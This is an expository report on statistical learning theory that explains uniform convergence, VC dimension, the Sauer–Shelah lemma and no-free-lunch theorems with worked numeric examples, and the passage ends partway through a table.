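# Learnability, uniform convergence, and why an algorithm can generalise on a problem that is not learnable

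## What it means to learn and to generalise

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. Its central question is when a finite sample is enough to choose a good rule for cases outside the sample, and how large the sample must be. The subject began in Russia in the 1960s, and its best-known result grew out of work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. The result is that a classification problem, in which a rule sorts each case into one of two kinds, is learnable exactly when the error rates of all the candidate rules on the sample approach their true error rates together as the sample grows. This condition is called uniform convergence.

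For a long time, learning in general also seemed to require uniform convergence. Then *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) described problems where a learner can succeed even though uniform convergence fails. In this wider setting, the deciding condition is stability, which means roughly that replacing one training example barely changes how well the learner's answer performs. These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. An algorithm may still do well on one particular source when the problem has no such guarantee. People easily confuse success on one source with a guarantee for all of them, partly because the terminology is muddled, so the definitions come first.

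### The setting

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain the setting with papayas. Someone wants to use a papaya's colour and softness to predict whether it will taste good. She tastes m papayas and records the colour and softness of each, and whether it tasted good. Each record is an example, z, and the m records together are the training sample, S.

The theory's only assumption about where examples come from is that each is drawn independently from the same probability distribution D. D can be any distribution, and the learner does not know it. The independence requirement limits where the theory applies. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, think independence is a safe assumption for images of digits written by many different people, but a badly wrong one in drug discovery, where chemists hand-pick the compounds they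 test.

The hypothesis class H is the set of candidate rules, which we must choose before looking at the data. For the papayas, H might contain every rectangle in the colour–softness plane, each representing the rule that papayas inside it are tasty and papayas outside it are not. A loss f(h, z) scores a hypothesis h on an example z. In classification, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. In general it can be any bounded number, and the calculations below assume it lies between 0 and 1.

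The risk F(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example from D, which in classification is the probability of a mistake. The learner cannot compute it because D is unknown, but can compute the empirical risk F_S(h), the average loss of h on the m training examples. The lowest risk in H may not be near zero, because two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and because H may contain no good rule.

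A learning rule is a function that takes a sample and returns a hypothesis from H. The most obvious one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns a hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk in H. Several hypotheses may tie for lowest, so ERM is a family of rules that differ in how they break ties. In classification, the same guarantees hold however ties are broken.

### One hypothesis and a thousand examples

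ERM relies on empirical risk as a stand-in for risk. How good a stand-in is it? Start with a single hypothesis h that somebody wrote down before any data arrived. Its losses on the m examples are independent random numbers, each with mean F(h), and F_S(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

P( |F_S(h) − F(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2m). For m = 1,000 that is √(3.689 / 2,000), or about 0.043. A classifier that gets 12% of a thousand examples wrong therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate between about 7.7% and 16.3%. The formula does not depend on D or on the complexity of h. The margin shrinks only as 1/√m, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,400 examples.

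The 95% is a probability over samples. With probability at most 5%, a sample of 1,000 gives h an empirical risk more than 0.043 away from its risk. We call such samples misleading about h.

A learner, by contrast, sees the sample before it picks a hypothesis. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which a learner's training error is far below its risk. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 from one half upwards. The rule memorises the sample, repeats the stored label for any input it has stored, and predicts +1 for every other input. Its training error is 0, but a fresh input is practically never one of the stored ones, so the rule is wrong half the time on fresh inputs. With 1,000 examples the difference between risk and empirical risk is 0.5, more than eleven times the Hoeffding margin, and it would still be 0.5 with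 a million.

Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each fixed hypothesis here, but it does not apply to the one the rule returns. It guarantees that few samples are misleading about any given hypothesis, but the misleading samples differ from one hypothesis to the next. Every sample S is misleading about the hypothesis that memorises S, and the rule returns that hypothesis.

Less contrived rules have a milder version of the same problem. Abu-Mostafa illustrates it in his Caltech lectures with fair coins. One coin comes up heads ten times in ten tosses about 0.1% of the time, but among a thousand coins the chance that at least one does so is over 60%. If each coin is a classifier that guesses at random and the tosses are ten training examples, ERM will more often than not choose a classifier with a perfect training score and a true error rate of one half. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*,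 compares the learner to someone who lets each archer in a field shoot once and sends the best shot to a competition. A larger field is more likely to contain a good archer, but it also contains more poor ones who might get lucky. Seldin adds that the richness of the field matters rather than the number of archers, because archers who shoot alike also get lucky together. For classifiers, the usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

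To estimate how good the chosen hypothesis is, one can hold back a thousand examples, let the rule choose without them, and measure the error of its choice on them. The choice does not depend on the held-out examples, so, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Hoeffding's inequality applies again, with the same margin of 0.043. But this only evaluates a hypothesis after it has been chosen. To justify choosing by training error, one wants samples on which training error is close to true error for every hypothesis in H. Uniform convergence is the condition that nearly all large samples are like this.

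### Gap and excess risk are different quantities

The generalisation gap of a hypothesis is the difference between its risk and its empirical risk, that is, between its expected error on new data and its error on the training sample. Its excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk in H, which Davenport and Romberg (2017) describe in their course notes as the difference between the classifier one chose and the best one could have chosen. A rule generalises under D if the generalisation gap of the hypothesis it returns goes to zero, on average over samples from D, as the sample grows, and it is consistent under D if the excess risk does.

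A rule can generalise without learning. Suppose 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, and a rule ignores the sample and always returns the hypothesis "no papaya is tasty", which has a true error rate of 70%. Because that hypothesis was fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 95% confidence, its training error on a thousand papayas will be within 4.3 percentage points of 70%, and this margin shrinks as the sample grows. The same argument holds for every distribution, so the rule always generalises. But if some rectangle in H has an error rate of 10%, the rule's excess risk is at least 60 percentage points, however large the sample.

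A rule can also be consistent without generalising, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give two examples. In both, a data point is a number between 0 and 1, and a hypothesis is any finite set of such numbers. In the first example, the loss is 1 when the data point falls outside the set and 0 otherwise. Under any continuous distribution, a fresh point falls in a given finite set with probability zero, so every hypothesis has risk 1. Every rule therefore has zero excess risk and is consistent under that distribution. ERM returns a set that contains the whole sample, so its empirical risk is 0, which leaves a gap of 1 between its empirical risk and its true risk.

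The second example is harder to dismiss as a case where there was nothing to learn. The loss is now 1 when the point falls inside the set, so the empty set has risk 0. Suppose a perverse rule returns the sample itself as its set, unless some point occurs twice in the sample, in which case it returns the empty set. Under a continuous distribution no point repeats, so the rule returns the sample. Its risk is 0, but its empirical risk is 1, because every training point lies in the set. Under a discrete distribution, with high probability, either a point repeats and the rule returns the empty set, or the sample covers so little of the distribution that its risk is at most of order log(m)/√m. The excess risk therefore goes to zero at one rate for all distributions, even though under the continuous ones the empirical risk differs from the true risk by 1, the largest gap possible. This cannot happen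 on a learnable classification problem, because uniform convergence holds there and keeps the gap small for every hypothesis a rule might return.

Neither quantity measures whether H was a sensible choice. If the best rectangle in H misclassifies 40% of papayas, a rule with zero excess risk also misclassifies 40%.

### For every distribution, or for each one separately

Consistency and the generalisation gap concern a learning rule under one distribution. The definitions of learnability and uniform convergence put "there is a sample size" before "for every distribution", so the same sample size must work for all distributions.

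| Property | Belongs to | What must become small | Order of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | a hypothesis class, with its loss | the largest difference between risk and empirical risk over all of H | for every tolerance there is a sample size that works for every D |
| Learnability | a problem: the examples, the class and the loss | the excess risk of some rule | there is a rule such that for every tolerance there is a sample size that works for every D |
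| Consistency | a rule under one D | the excess risk of that rule | given D, for every tolerance there is a sample size, which may depend on D |
| Small generalisation gap | a rule under one D | the gap of that rule | given D, for every tolerance there is a sample size, which may depend on D |

A rule can have a large enough sample size for each distribution without having one that is large enough for all of them. Suppose the memorising rule is applied to the whole numbers instead of the interval. It gives each number its most frequent label in the sample, and gives 0 to any number it has not seen. Let H contain every possible labelling. Under any one distribution, the total probability of the unseen numbers shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and so does the excess risk. The rule is therefore consistent under every distribution. But if the sample size is fixed at 1,000 first, the distribution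 can then be chosen to be uniform over a million numbers that all have the label 1. The sample covers at most a thousand of them, so the rule is wrong at least 99.9% of the time. A sample of a million does just as badly on a billion numbers.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count a problem as learnable only if the guarantee holds with one sample size for all distributions, because only then does the learner know in advance how many examples to collect. Sterkenburg describes an intermediate notion, nonuniform learnability, in which the sample size may depend on which hypothesis in H the learner wants to compete with, but not on D.

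"Small" excess risk can be defined in two ways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues average the excess risk over all possible samples. The textbook uses the older formulation, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires the excess risk to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for an unrepresentative sample (every papaya she tasted happened to be bad), and the ε allows for the fine detail that even a representative sample misses. For a bounded loss, the same problems are learnable under both formulations, though the number of examples needed for a given level of confidence can differ.

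### How authors use the words

"Generalise" causes much confusion in this field because it has several meanings. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use it, as above, for a small difference between risk and empirical risk. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) uses "generalization gap" for the distance between the learned function and the best possible one, which is an excess risk. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College use "generalization error" for the risk itself. "The network generalises" can therefore mean that the network's test error is close to its training error, close to the best achievable, or just low.

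The Harvey Mudd slides call a single hypothesis "consistent" if it makes no mistakes on the training sample. Elsewhere the word describes a rule, which some authors compare with the best hypothesis in H and others with the best classifier of any kind. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call the second version Bayes-consistency. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that some authors also include a small generalisation gap in the definition.

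The term "universally consistent" has two meanings in these papers. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf, like Sterkenburg, use it for a rule that is consistent under every distribution, even if its speed of convergence varies without limit from one distribution to the next. The memorising rule on the whole numbers is universally consistent in this sense. The 2010 paper uses the term only for a rule with one rate for all distributions, which the memorising rule lacks. A theorem about universally consistent rules can therefore become false when carried from one paper to another that defines the term differently.

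From here on, "generalises" refers only to the gap and "consistent" only to the excess risk relative to H, each under a stated distribution. "Learnable" means that one rule is consistent at one rate for every distribution. This report uses "consistent at one rate for every distribution" where the 2010 paper uses "universally consistent".

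## Why uniform convergence makes training error a safe guide

Suppose the sample is one on which every hypothesis in H has an empirical risk within ε of its risk. Let ĥ be the hypothesis that ERM returns and h* the one with the lowest risk in H. Then

F(ĥ) ≤ F_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ F_S(h*) + ε ≤ F(h*) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the assumption, once for ĥ and once for h*. The middle step holds because ĥ minimises empirical risk. The excess risk of ERM is therefore at most 2ε. The argument does not depend on how ERM breaks ties or on the loss being 0 or 1. If a rule picks a hypothesis whose empirical risk is within η of the lowest, its excess risk is at most 2ε + η.

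The last step needs only Hoeffding's inequality, because h* depends on D but not on the sample. The first step needs uniform convergence, because ĥ does depend on the sample. Sterkenburg uses the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin's phrase "what you see is what you get" for samples on which every hypothesis has a training error close to its true error.

### Finite classes

If H is finite, Hoeffding's inequality and one elementary fact are enough to prove uniform convergence. The fact is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For each hypothesis, the samples that are misleading about it by more than ε have a total probability of at most 2·exp(−2mε²). The probability of drawing a sample that is misleading about any hypothesis at all is then at most |H| times that, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Setting this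 equal to δ, the probability of failure we are willing to accept, gives

ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m )

With 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is √(10.6 / 2,000), or about 0.073, compared with 0.043 for a single hypothesis. So if ERM picks a classifier with a training error of 12%, then with 95% confidence its true error is between 4.7% and 19.3%, and no other classifier in the class has a true error more than 14.6 percentage points lower.

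The margin depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so a million hypotheses widen it only to 0.094. The formula also explains the thousand fair coins in Abu-Mostafa's lecture. With ten tosses each, the margin is 0.73, which is larger than the 0.5 gap between a fair coin's chance of heads and the result when it comes up heads every time.

The formula gives no useful bound for an infinite class, and most classes of interest are infinite, including the rectangles in the papaya example. *Understanding Machine Learning* describes a rough workaround. A computer stores each parameter in, say, 64 bits, so a class with one parameter has at most 2⁶⁴ members, and the union bound gives a margin of 0.155 at 1,000 examples. But with 32-bit numbers the margin for the same class is 0.114, and it would be odd if the difficulty of learning depended on the number format.

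The main problem with the union bound is that it counts similar hypotheses separately, even though their training errors tend to be misleading on the same samples. For example, the rules "tasty if the softness is below 5" and "tasty if the softness is below 5.001" disagree only about papayas with softness between the two values, so a sample that is misleading about one is almost certainly misleading about the other.

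### Comparing two samples

Hypotheses that give the same labels to all m sample points have the same empirical risk. There are at most 2^m ways to label m points, so even an infinite class has only finitely many patterns of mistakes on a sample. This does not solve the problem by itself, because two hypotheses that agree on the whole sample can disagree elsewhere and have different risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, removed the risk from the problem by comparing the sample S with a second sample S′ of the same size, which exists only in the proof. This technique is now called symmetrisation.

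Suppose S is misleading by more than ε about some hypothesis h, and draw a second sample S′ independently. Because h was fixed before S′ was drawn, Chebyshev's inequality shows that if m is at least 2/ε², the empirical risk of h on S′ is within ε/2 of its risk with probability at least one half. In that case, the empirical risks of h on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The probability that S is misleading by more than ε about some hypothesis is therefore at most twice the probability that S and S′ disagree by more than ε/2 about some hypothesis.

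Next, we pool the 2m examples and ignore which sample each came from. The examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so every way of dividing the pool into two halves is equally likely. We can therefore fix the pool first and divide it at random afterwards. Once the pool is fixed, hypotheses that label its 2m points identically have the same error rates on each half, so we need to consider only a finite number of labellings. Each labelling makes some number of mistakes on the pool, and its error rates on the two halves differ by more than ε/2 only if the division puts many more of those mistakes in one half than in the other. Vapnik and Chervonenkis bounded the probability of this by 2·exp(−ε²m/8) for each labelling.

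The union bound now works, because the list of labellings was complete before the random division. The result is

P( largest gap between risk and empirical risk over H > ε ) ≤ 4 · τ(2m) · exp(−ε²m/8)

Here τ(2m) is the largest number of different labellings that H can produce on any 2m points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis named τ the growth function. It replaces the |H| in the bound for finite classes. The exponent is weaker, ε²m/8 instead of the 2ε²m in Hoeffding's inequality, because the proof uses a second sample.

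### Counting labellings

The bound's usefulness depends on how fast τ grows. If, for every m, H can produce all 2^m labellings of some set of m points, then τ(2m) is 2^(2m), which grows much faster than the exponential factor shrinks, and the right-hand side is always above 1. If τ grows only like a power of m, the exponential factor shrinks faster than τ grows, and the right-hand side goes to zero.

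Nothing lies between these two cases. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the growth function either equals 2^m for every m or never exceeds a fixed power of m plus one. The VC dimension d marks the point where a class leaves the first pattern: it is the largest m for which τ(m) = 2^m, and it is infinite if there is no largest one. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives the exact limit for a class of finite VC dimension:

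τ(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m, so the sum counts the subsets with at most d points. When m is larger than d + 1, the sum is at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. For d = 4 and m = 1000, the sum limits the number of labellings to about 42 billion, out of 2^1000 possible labellings, a number with 302 digits.

*Understanding Machine Learning* proves the lemma by proving a slightly stronger statement, that the number of labellings a class produces on m points is at most the number of subsets of those points that it shatters. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and every class counts as shattering the empty set. The lemma follows because a class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d points.

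We prove the claim by induction on the number of points. With a single point, a class produces either one labelling and shatters only the empty set, or two labellings and shatters the point as well. For m points, we set one point c aside and look at the labellings of the others. Some of them force the label of c, and some leave it free, meaning that the class contains hypotheses that agree on the other points and differ on c. The number of labellings of all m points is therefore the number of labellings of the others plus the number of those that leave c free. By the induction hypothesis, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets without c. For the second, we apply the induction hypothesis to only the hypotheses that come in such pairs. If they shatter a subset of the other points, they also shatter that subset with c added, because c can take either label each time. The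 second number is thus at most the number of shattered subsets that contain c. Adding the two bounds counts every shattered subset once, which proves the claim.

The lemma's bound cannot be improved, since the class of all labellings with at most d ones attains it exactly. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) proves a similarly exact version for more than two labels.

Putting the lemma into the bound and solving for ε gives

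ε = √( (8/m) · ( d·ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ) )

where m is the number of examples, d the VC dimension and δ the probability of failure. Because ln(m)/m goes to zero, so does ε. D does not appear, so the rate is the same for every distribution. A finite VC dimension is thus enough for uniform convergence and, by the inequality at the start of this section, for learning by ERM.

The rectangles in the papaya example have VC dimension 4. They can shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but they can't shatter any set of five, because a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point of the set also contains the rest. At 95% confidence, the bound gives rectangles a margin of 0.52 with 1,000 examples, 0.18 with 10,000 and 0.064 with 100,000.

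### Thresholds on a line

An even simpler class uses only softness. Each hypothesis has the form "tasty if the softness is below a", for some number a. These thresholds shatter any single papaya, because a can be above or below its softness. They cannot shatter two papayas of different softness, because any threshold that labels the softer one tasty also labels the firmer one tasty. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many thresholds.

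When m papayas all differ in softness, a threshold's labelling depends only on how many of them fall below a, which can be any number from 0 to m. Thresholds therefore produce m + 1 labellings, exactly the upper bound in the Sauer–Shelah lemma for d = 1. For twenty papayas, that is 21 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings.

With τ(2m) = 2m + 1, the 1971 bound becomes 4(2m + 1)·exp(−ε²m/8). Setting it equal to 0.05 gives ε = 0.31 for 1,000 examples and 0.107 for 10,000. ERM's excess risk is at most 2ε, which is 0.62 for 1,000 examples and 0.21 for 10,000. The first guarantee is worthless, and the second is not much better.

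A much sharper bound is available for thresholds. Suppose no papaya on the island is tasty. A threshold a then mislabels exactly the papayas below it, so its empirical risk is the fraction of the sample below a and its risk is the probability that a papaya falls below a. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which *Nonparametric hazard rate estimation with associated kernels and minimax bandwidth choice* (2025) uses in its standard form, bounds the probability that the two risks differ by η or more for some threshold by 2·exp(−2mη²). Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a single hypothesis, but here it holds for all thresholds together. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) derives the result from a standard theorem about random processes.

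| Hypotheses | Method | Margin, 1,000 examples | Margin, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | Hoeffding | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | Union bound | 0.073 | 0.023 |
| All thresholds, every label the same | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| All thresholds | 1971 bound | 0.31 | 0.107 |
| All rectangles | 1971 bound with the Sauer–Shelah lemma | 0.52 | 0.18 |

In this case the 1971 bound is seven to eight times too wide, and it needs about 70,000 examples instead of 1,000 to reach the margin of 0.043. The slack comes from the proof. The second sample weakens the exponent, and the union bound over 2m + 1 labellings ignores the fact that neighbouring labellings differ on only one papaya. Such bounds are usually criticised because they cover the worst possible distribution and, as *VC Theory Overview*, an online introduction to the subject, explains, can therefore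 require far more data than a typical problem needs. This doesn't explain the gap here, since the sharper inequality also holds for every distribution of softness.

Better proofs remove much of this slack. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the number of examples needed for uniform convergence as a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², without the factor of ln m. No proof can improve on this by more than a constant factor. So the VC dimension gives the right order of magnitude for the worst distribution, even though the 1971 numbers are far too pessimistic.

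Uniform convergence can also be stronger than necessary for ERM to succeed. Suppose that some threshold a* makes no mistakes and that softness varies continuously. ERM then returns a threshold between the softest tasty papaya in the sample and the firmest one that is not tasty. If we mark off a strip on each side of a* so that a fresh papaya falls into each with probability ε, ERM's risk can exceed ε only if one of the strips contains no papaya from the sample. For each strip, the probability of that is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough. With 1,000 examples, ERM's risk is at most 0.0037 with 95% confidence, whereas even a uniform convergence margin of 0.043 would guarantee only a risk of at most 0.086. Poor hypotheses are easy to rule out when a perfect one exists, because a single mistake on the sample is enough. A classifier with a true error rate of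 5% has only about a 1 in 10²² chance of classifying all 1,000 examples correctly.

### One parameter and an infinite VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class can differ from its number of parameters. The two are equal for thresholds, where both are 1, and for rectangles, where both are 4. But the class of rules that label a number x with 1 when sin(ax) is positive and with 0 otherwise has one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension. LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* explains why with the image of a slalom. For any labelling of the points, some sine wave weaves between them, passing above the points with one label and below those with the other.

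An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* suggests a proof that uses binary digits. If a is 2^k·π and x lies between 0 and 1, then sin(ax) is positive when the k-th binary digit of x is 0 and negative when it is 1, provided that x has another 1 after that digit. To shatter d points, we number the 2^d labellings from 1 and choose the binary digits of each point. The k-th digit is 0 if labelling k gives the point the label 1, and 1 otherwise, and we add an extra 1 at the end. Setting a = 2^k·π then produces labelling k. For two points, this gives 0.11001 and 0.10101 in binary, or 0.78125 and 0.65625. Setting a to 2π, 4π, 8π and 16π labels this pair (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) respectively.

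The same construction works for any number of points, so τ(m) is always 2^m and the 1971 bound is above 1 for every sample size. On a sample of shattered points, ERM reaches a training error of zero even if the labels came from coin tosses, so this is no evidence that the labels follow a rule. The number of parameters is a poor measure of richness because a single real number can hold unlimited information in its digits. Storing a in 64 bits makes the class finite, with a VC dimension of at most 64, though this bound again depends on the number format.

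Uniform convergence can hold under a particular distribution D even when H has infinite VC dimension. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that it holds under D exactly when the average base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings H produces on a random sample of size m, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. In the previous section, the memorising rule was consistent under every distribution on the class of all labellings of the whole numbers, but had no common rate. For this class, the logarithm is the number of different whole numbers in the sample. Under any one distribution, repeats become so common that this number divided by m goes to zero. Uniform convergence therefore holds under each distribution, but it can be arbitrarily slow, depending on the distribution.

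### From Moscow to PAC learning

The first uniform convergence result is older than learning theory. In the 1930s Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved uniform convergence for the case that corresponds to thresholds on a line, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis later derived Glivenko's theorem as an example of their own result. Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow, where learning machines were a popular subject in the 1960s. They had drafted their results by July 1966, first announced them in a three-page note, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events* (1968), and published the full proofs in Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971).

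*In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) describes the short note as historically more interesting than the famous 1971 paper, because the page limit forced Vapnik and Chervonenkis to keep only what they thought essential. Its introduction already mentions learning algorithms as the reason for wanting a uniform law. The note stated the result about counting labellings without a proof, and Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published one in 1972. Sauer got the question from Paul Erdős, and Shelah needed the result for mathematical logic. Sauer's version was sharper than the one in the 1971 paper, where the power of m is one higher than necessary. For thresholds, the general theorem in that paper gives m² + 1 labellings instead of m + 1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a book on pattern recognition in 1974. According to Bottou, their later work separated three parts of the study of a learning method,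 which are how well the class can approximate the truth, how well a sample can identify a good member of the class, and how hard the computation is.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached learning from the theory of computation and asked which classes of logical formulas a program could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. This was the origin of the PAC formulation. Valiant's version also required the program's running time to grow only polynomially with the size of the formula, the number of variables and the accuracy demanded.

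Uniform convergence guarantees that ERM's answer is good, but not that anyone can compute it in reasonable time. Valiant pointed out that if secure ciphers exist, no feasible algorithm can learn the class of all small logical circuits. Yet the logarithm of the number of circuits of a given size is modest, so by the union bound a modest sample makes training error reliable. The difficulty is finding a circuit with low training error.

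In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) joined the two lines of work. They set computing time aside at first and assumed that some member of the class labels every example correctly. They showed that if the VC dimension is d, any rule that returns a member of the class with no training mistakes has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given at least as many examples as the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε). For thresholds, with both ε and δ at 0.05, this is 1,284 examples. The two-strip argument needs only 74, so the general bound is again much looser.

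The VC dimension can also give a smaller bound on the number of examples needed, even for finite classes. Blumer and colleagues considered linear classifiers on n yes/no inputs. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) of these, so for a fixed accuracy the union bound grows like n². Their VC dimension is at most n + 1, so the VC bound grows only like n. The same paper proved the converse, that no rule can learn a class of infinite VC dimension.

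## Why a class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable

If H has infinite VC dimension, then for any sample size m it shatters some set of 2m points, meaning that it can label them in every possible way. To prove that no rule can learn H, we label these points by tossing coins. A sample of m examples then carries no information about the labels of the points it leaves out, yet some hypothesis in H matches every toss. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

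### The coin-tossing proof

Fix a learning rule and a sample size m. Let C be a set of 2m points that H shatters, and let D be the uniform distribution on C. Before sampling, we give each point a fixed label by tossing a fair coin. Because H shatters C, some hypothesis in H matches all 2m labels, so the lowest risk in H is always 0.

The rule receives m examples, which contain at most m different points, so at least half of C remains unseen. The rule's prediction at an unseen point depends only on the sample, and the coin for that point did not affect the sample. The prediction is therefore wrong with probability one half, whatever the rule. The expected risk is at least ½ × ½ = ¼.

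This is an average over the samples and over all 2^(2m) labellings. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so for at least one labelling the rule's expected risk over the samples alone is at least ¼. That labelling gives a single distribution D on which some hypothesis in H makes no mistakes and the rule has an expected excess risk of at least ¼. Since m was arbitrary, no rate that goes to zero can hold for every distribution, so H is not learnable.

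The smallest case uses the points 0.78125 and 0.65625, which the sine rules with a = 2π, 4π, 8π and 16π label in all four ways. Suppose a learner has one example, the point 0.78125 with label 1. Of the four rules, only those with a = 8π and 16π fit it, and they label 0.65625 differently. Averaged over the four labellings, the risk of any learner with one example is at least ¼.

For larger samples the bound of ¼ is loose, because some points are drawn more than once. On average, 1,000 draws from 2,000 points leave about 61% of them unseen, so the expected risk is at least 0.30. A larger shattered set raises the bound further. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 points, the expected risk is at least 0.495, which is hardly better than guessing.

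The argument also rules out PAC learning, which requires a small excess risk with high probability. Because risk never exceeds 1, an expected risk of ¼ implies that the risk is at least ⅛ with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises a textbook version of the theorem in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer.

The proof holds for almost any rule, including one that is randomised, runs for ever, or returns a classifier outside H. It also gives a bound for classes of finite VC dimension d. For any such rule and any sample size m < d, some distribution on d shattered points makes the expected excess risk at least (d − m)/2d. With a class of VC dimension 1,000, a rule therefore needs more than 500 examples to guarantee an expected excess risk below ¼.

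### The hard distribution comes after the sample size

The proof fixes the rule and the sample size before choosing the distribution. For a rule given 1,000 examples, it chooses a distribution that is uniform over 2,000 points, on which the rule fails. A rule that memorises labels does well on that distribution once it has 20,000 examples, because it can be wrong only on points it has not seen, and their total probability is about 0.00005 on average. Making the memorising rule fail with 20,000 examples requires a new distribution, over 40,000 points or more, and the rule does well on that one too with a still larger sample.

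The theorem shows that for every rule and every sample size there is a distribution on which the rule's expected excess risk is at least ¼. For some rules, however, no single distribution keeps the excess risk above ¼ at every sample size. For example, the memorising rule on the whole numbers is consistent under every distribution, although the class of all labellings of the whole numbers has infinite VC dimension.

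The hard distribution also depends on the learning rule. For any labelling, a rule that always returns it is correct without any data, so no labelling is hard for every rule.

Antos and Lugosi find lower bounds of this type unsatisfactory because they bound the largest error over all distributions at each sample size, so they don't show how the error falls under any one distribution as the sample grows. According to *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), a problem may be unlearnable although the error falls exponentially fast under each distribution.

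A single distribution can still make a rule learn slowly. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) contrast their own bounds, where the bad distribution changes with the sample size, with an earlier theorem of Devroye's, where it is fixed. For any rule and any sequence of positive numbers that goes to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution under which the rule's expected error is, for infinitely many sample sizes, at least the lowest achievable error plus the corresponding number in the sequence, or at least one half if that is smaller. The rule may still be consistent under that distribution, since the sequence goes to zero, but no rate fixed in advance holds for every distribution.

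### A bias that the data cannot supply

Every rule fails because the coin tosses make all labellings equally likely. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this by counting. Consider functions from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and suppose a learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equally many of them take each of the nineteen possible values at 0. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives 0 there, while x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced modulo 19, also fits and gives 9.

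Each of the two functions belongs to a class of only 361 functions, and the union bound gives the same guarantee for all classes of the same size. Smaller classes get tighter guarantees, but the theory gives no reason to prefer the class that contains f(x) = x. If the chosen class contains no good approximation to the truth, ERM will have a small excess risk but a high risk. Sterkenburg therefore calls such guarantees model-relative.

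Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier problems does not settle the choice either, because predicting the next problem from past ones is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. The count gives equal weight to every function, although nobody believes that all functions are equally likely in real problems. But the belief that some functions are likelier has to come from somewhere other than the sample, and in the classical theory it enters through the choice of H.

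### The fundamental theorem

We can now state the central result for classification. For a class H of yes/no classifiers with the 0–1 loss, and apart from technical conditions on measurability, four statements are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds for H.
- Every ERM rule is consistent at one rate for every distribution.
- H is learnable.

Finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, by the 1971 bound and the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Uniform convergence implies that every ERM rule succeeds, because it limits ERM's excess risk to 2ε. If every ERM rule succeeds, then some rule does. If some rule succeeds, the VC dimension must be finite, because the coin-tossing proof shows that a class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable. The statements are therefore equivalent.

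An easier task is the realisable case, where the learner may assume that some hypothesis in H makes no mistakes. The general case is called agnostic. The four statements remain equivalent if we require learning only in the realisable case, because the distribution in the coin-tossing proof always has a perfect hypothesis in H.

The theorem implies that if ERM fails to learn a class, no other rule can learn it. If ERM succeeds, a better rule can only reduce the number of examples needed, by an amount that depends on whether a perfect hypothesis exists. In the table, d is the VC dimension, ε is the excess risk that the learner tolerates, and δ is the probability of failure. The formulas omit constant factors.

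| | ERM, on the worst classes | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Some hypothesis in H is perfect | (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε | (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε |
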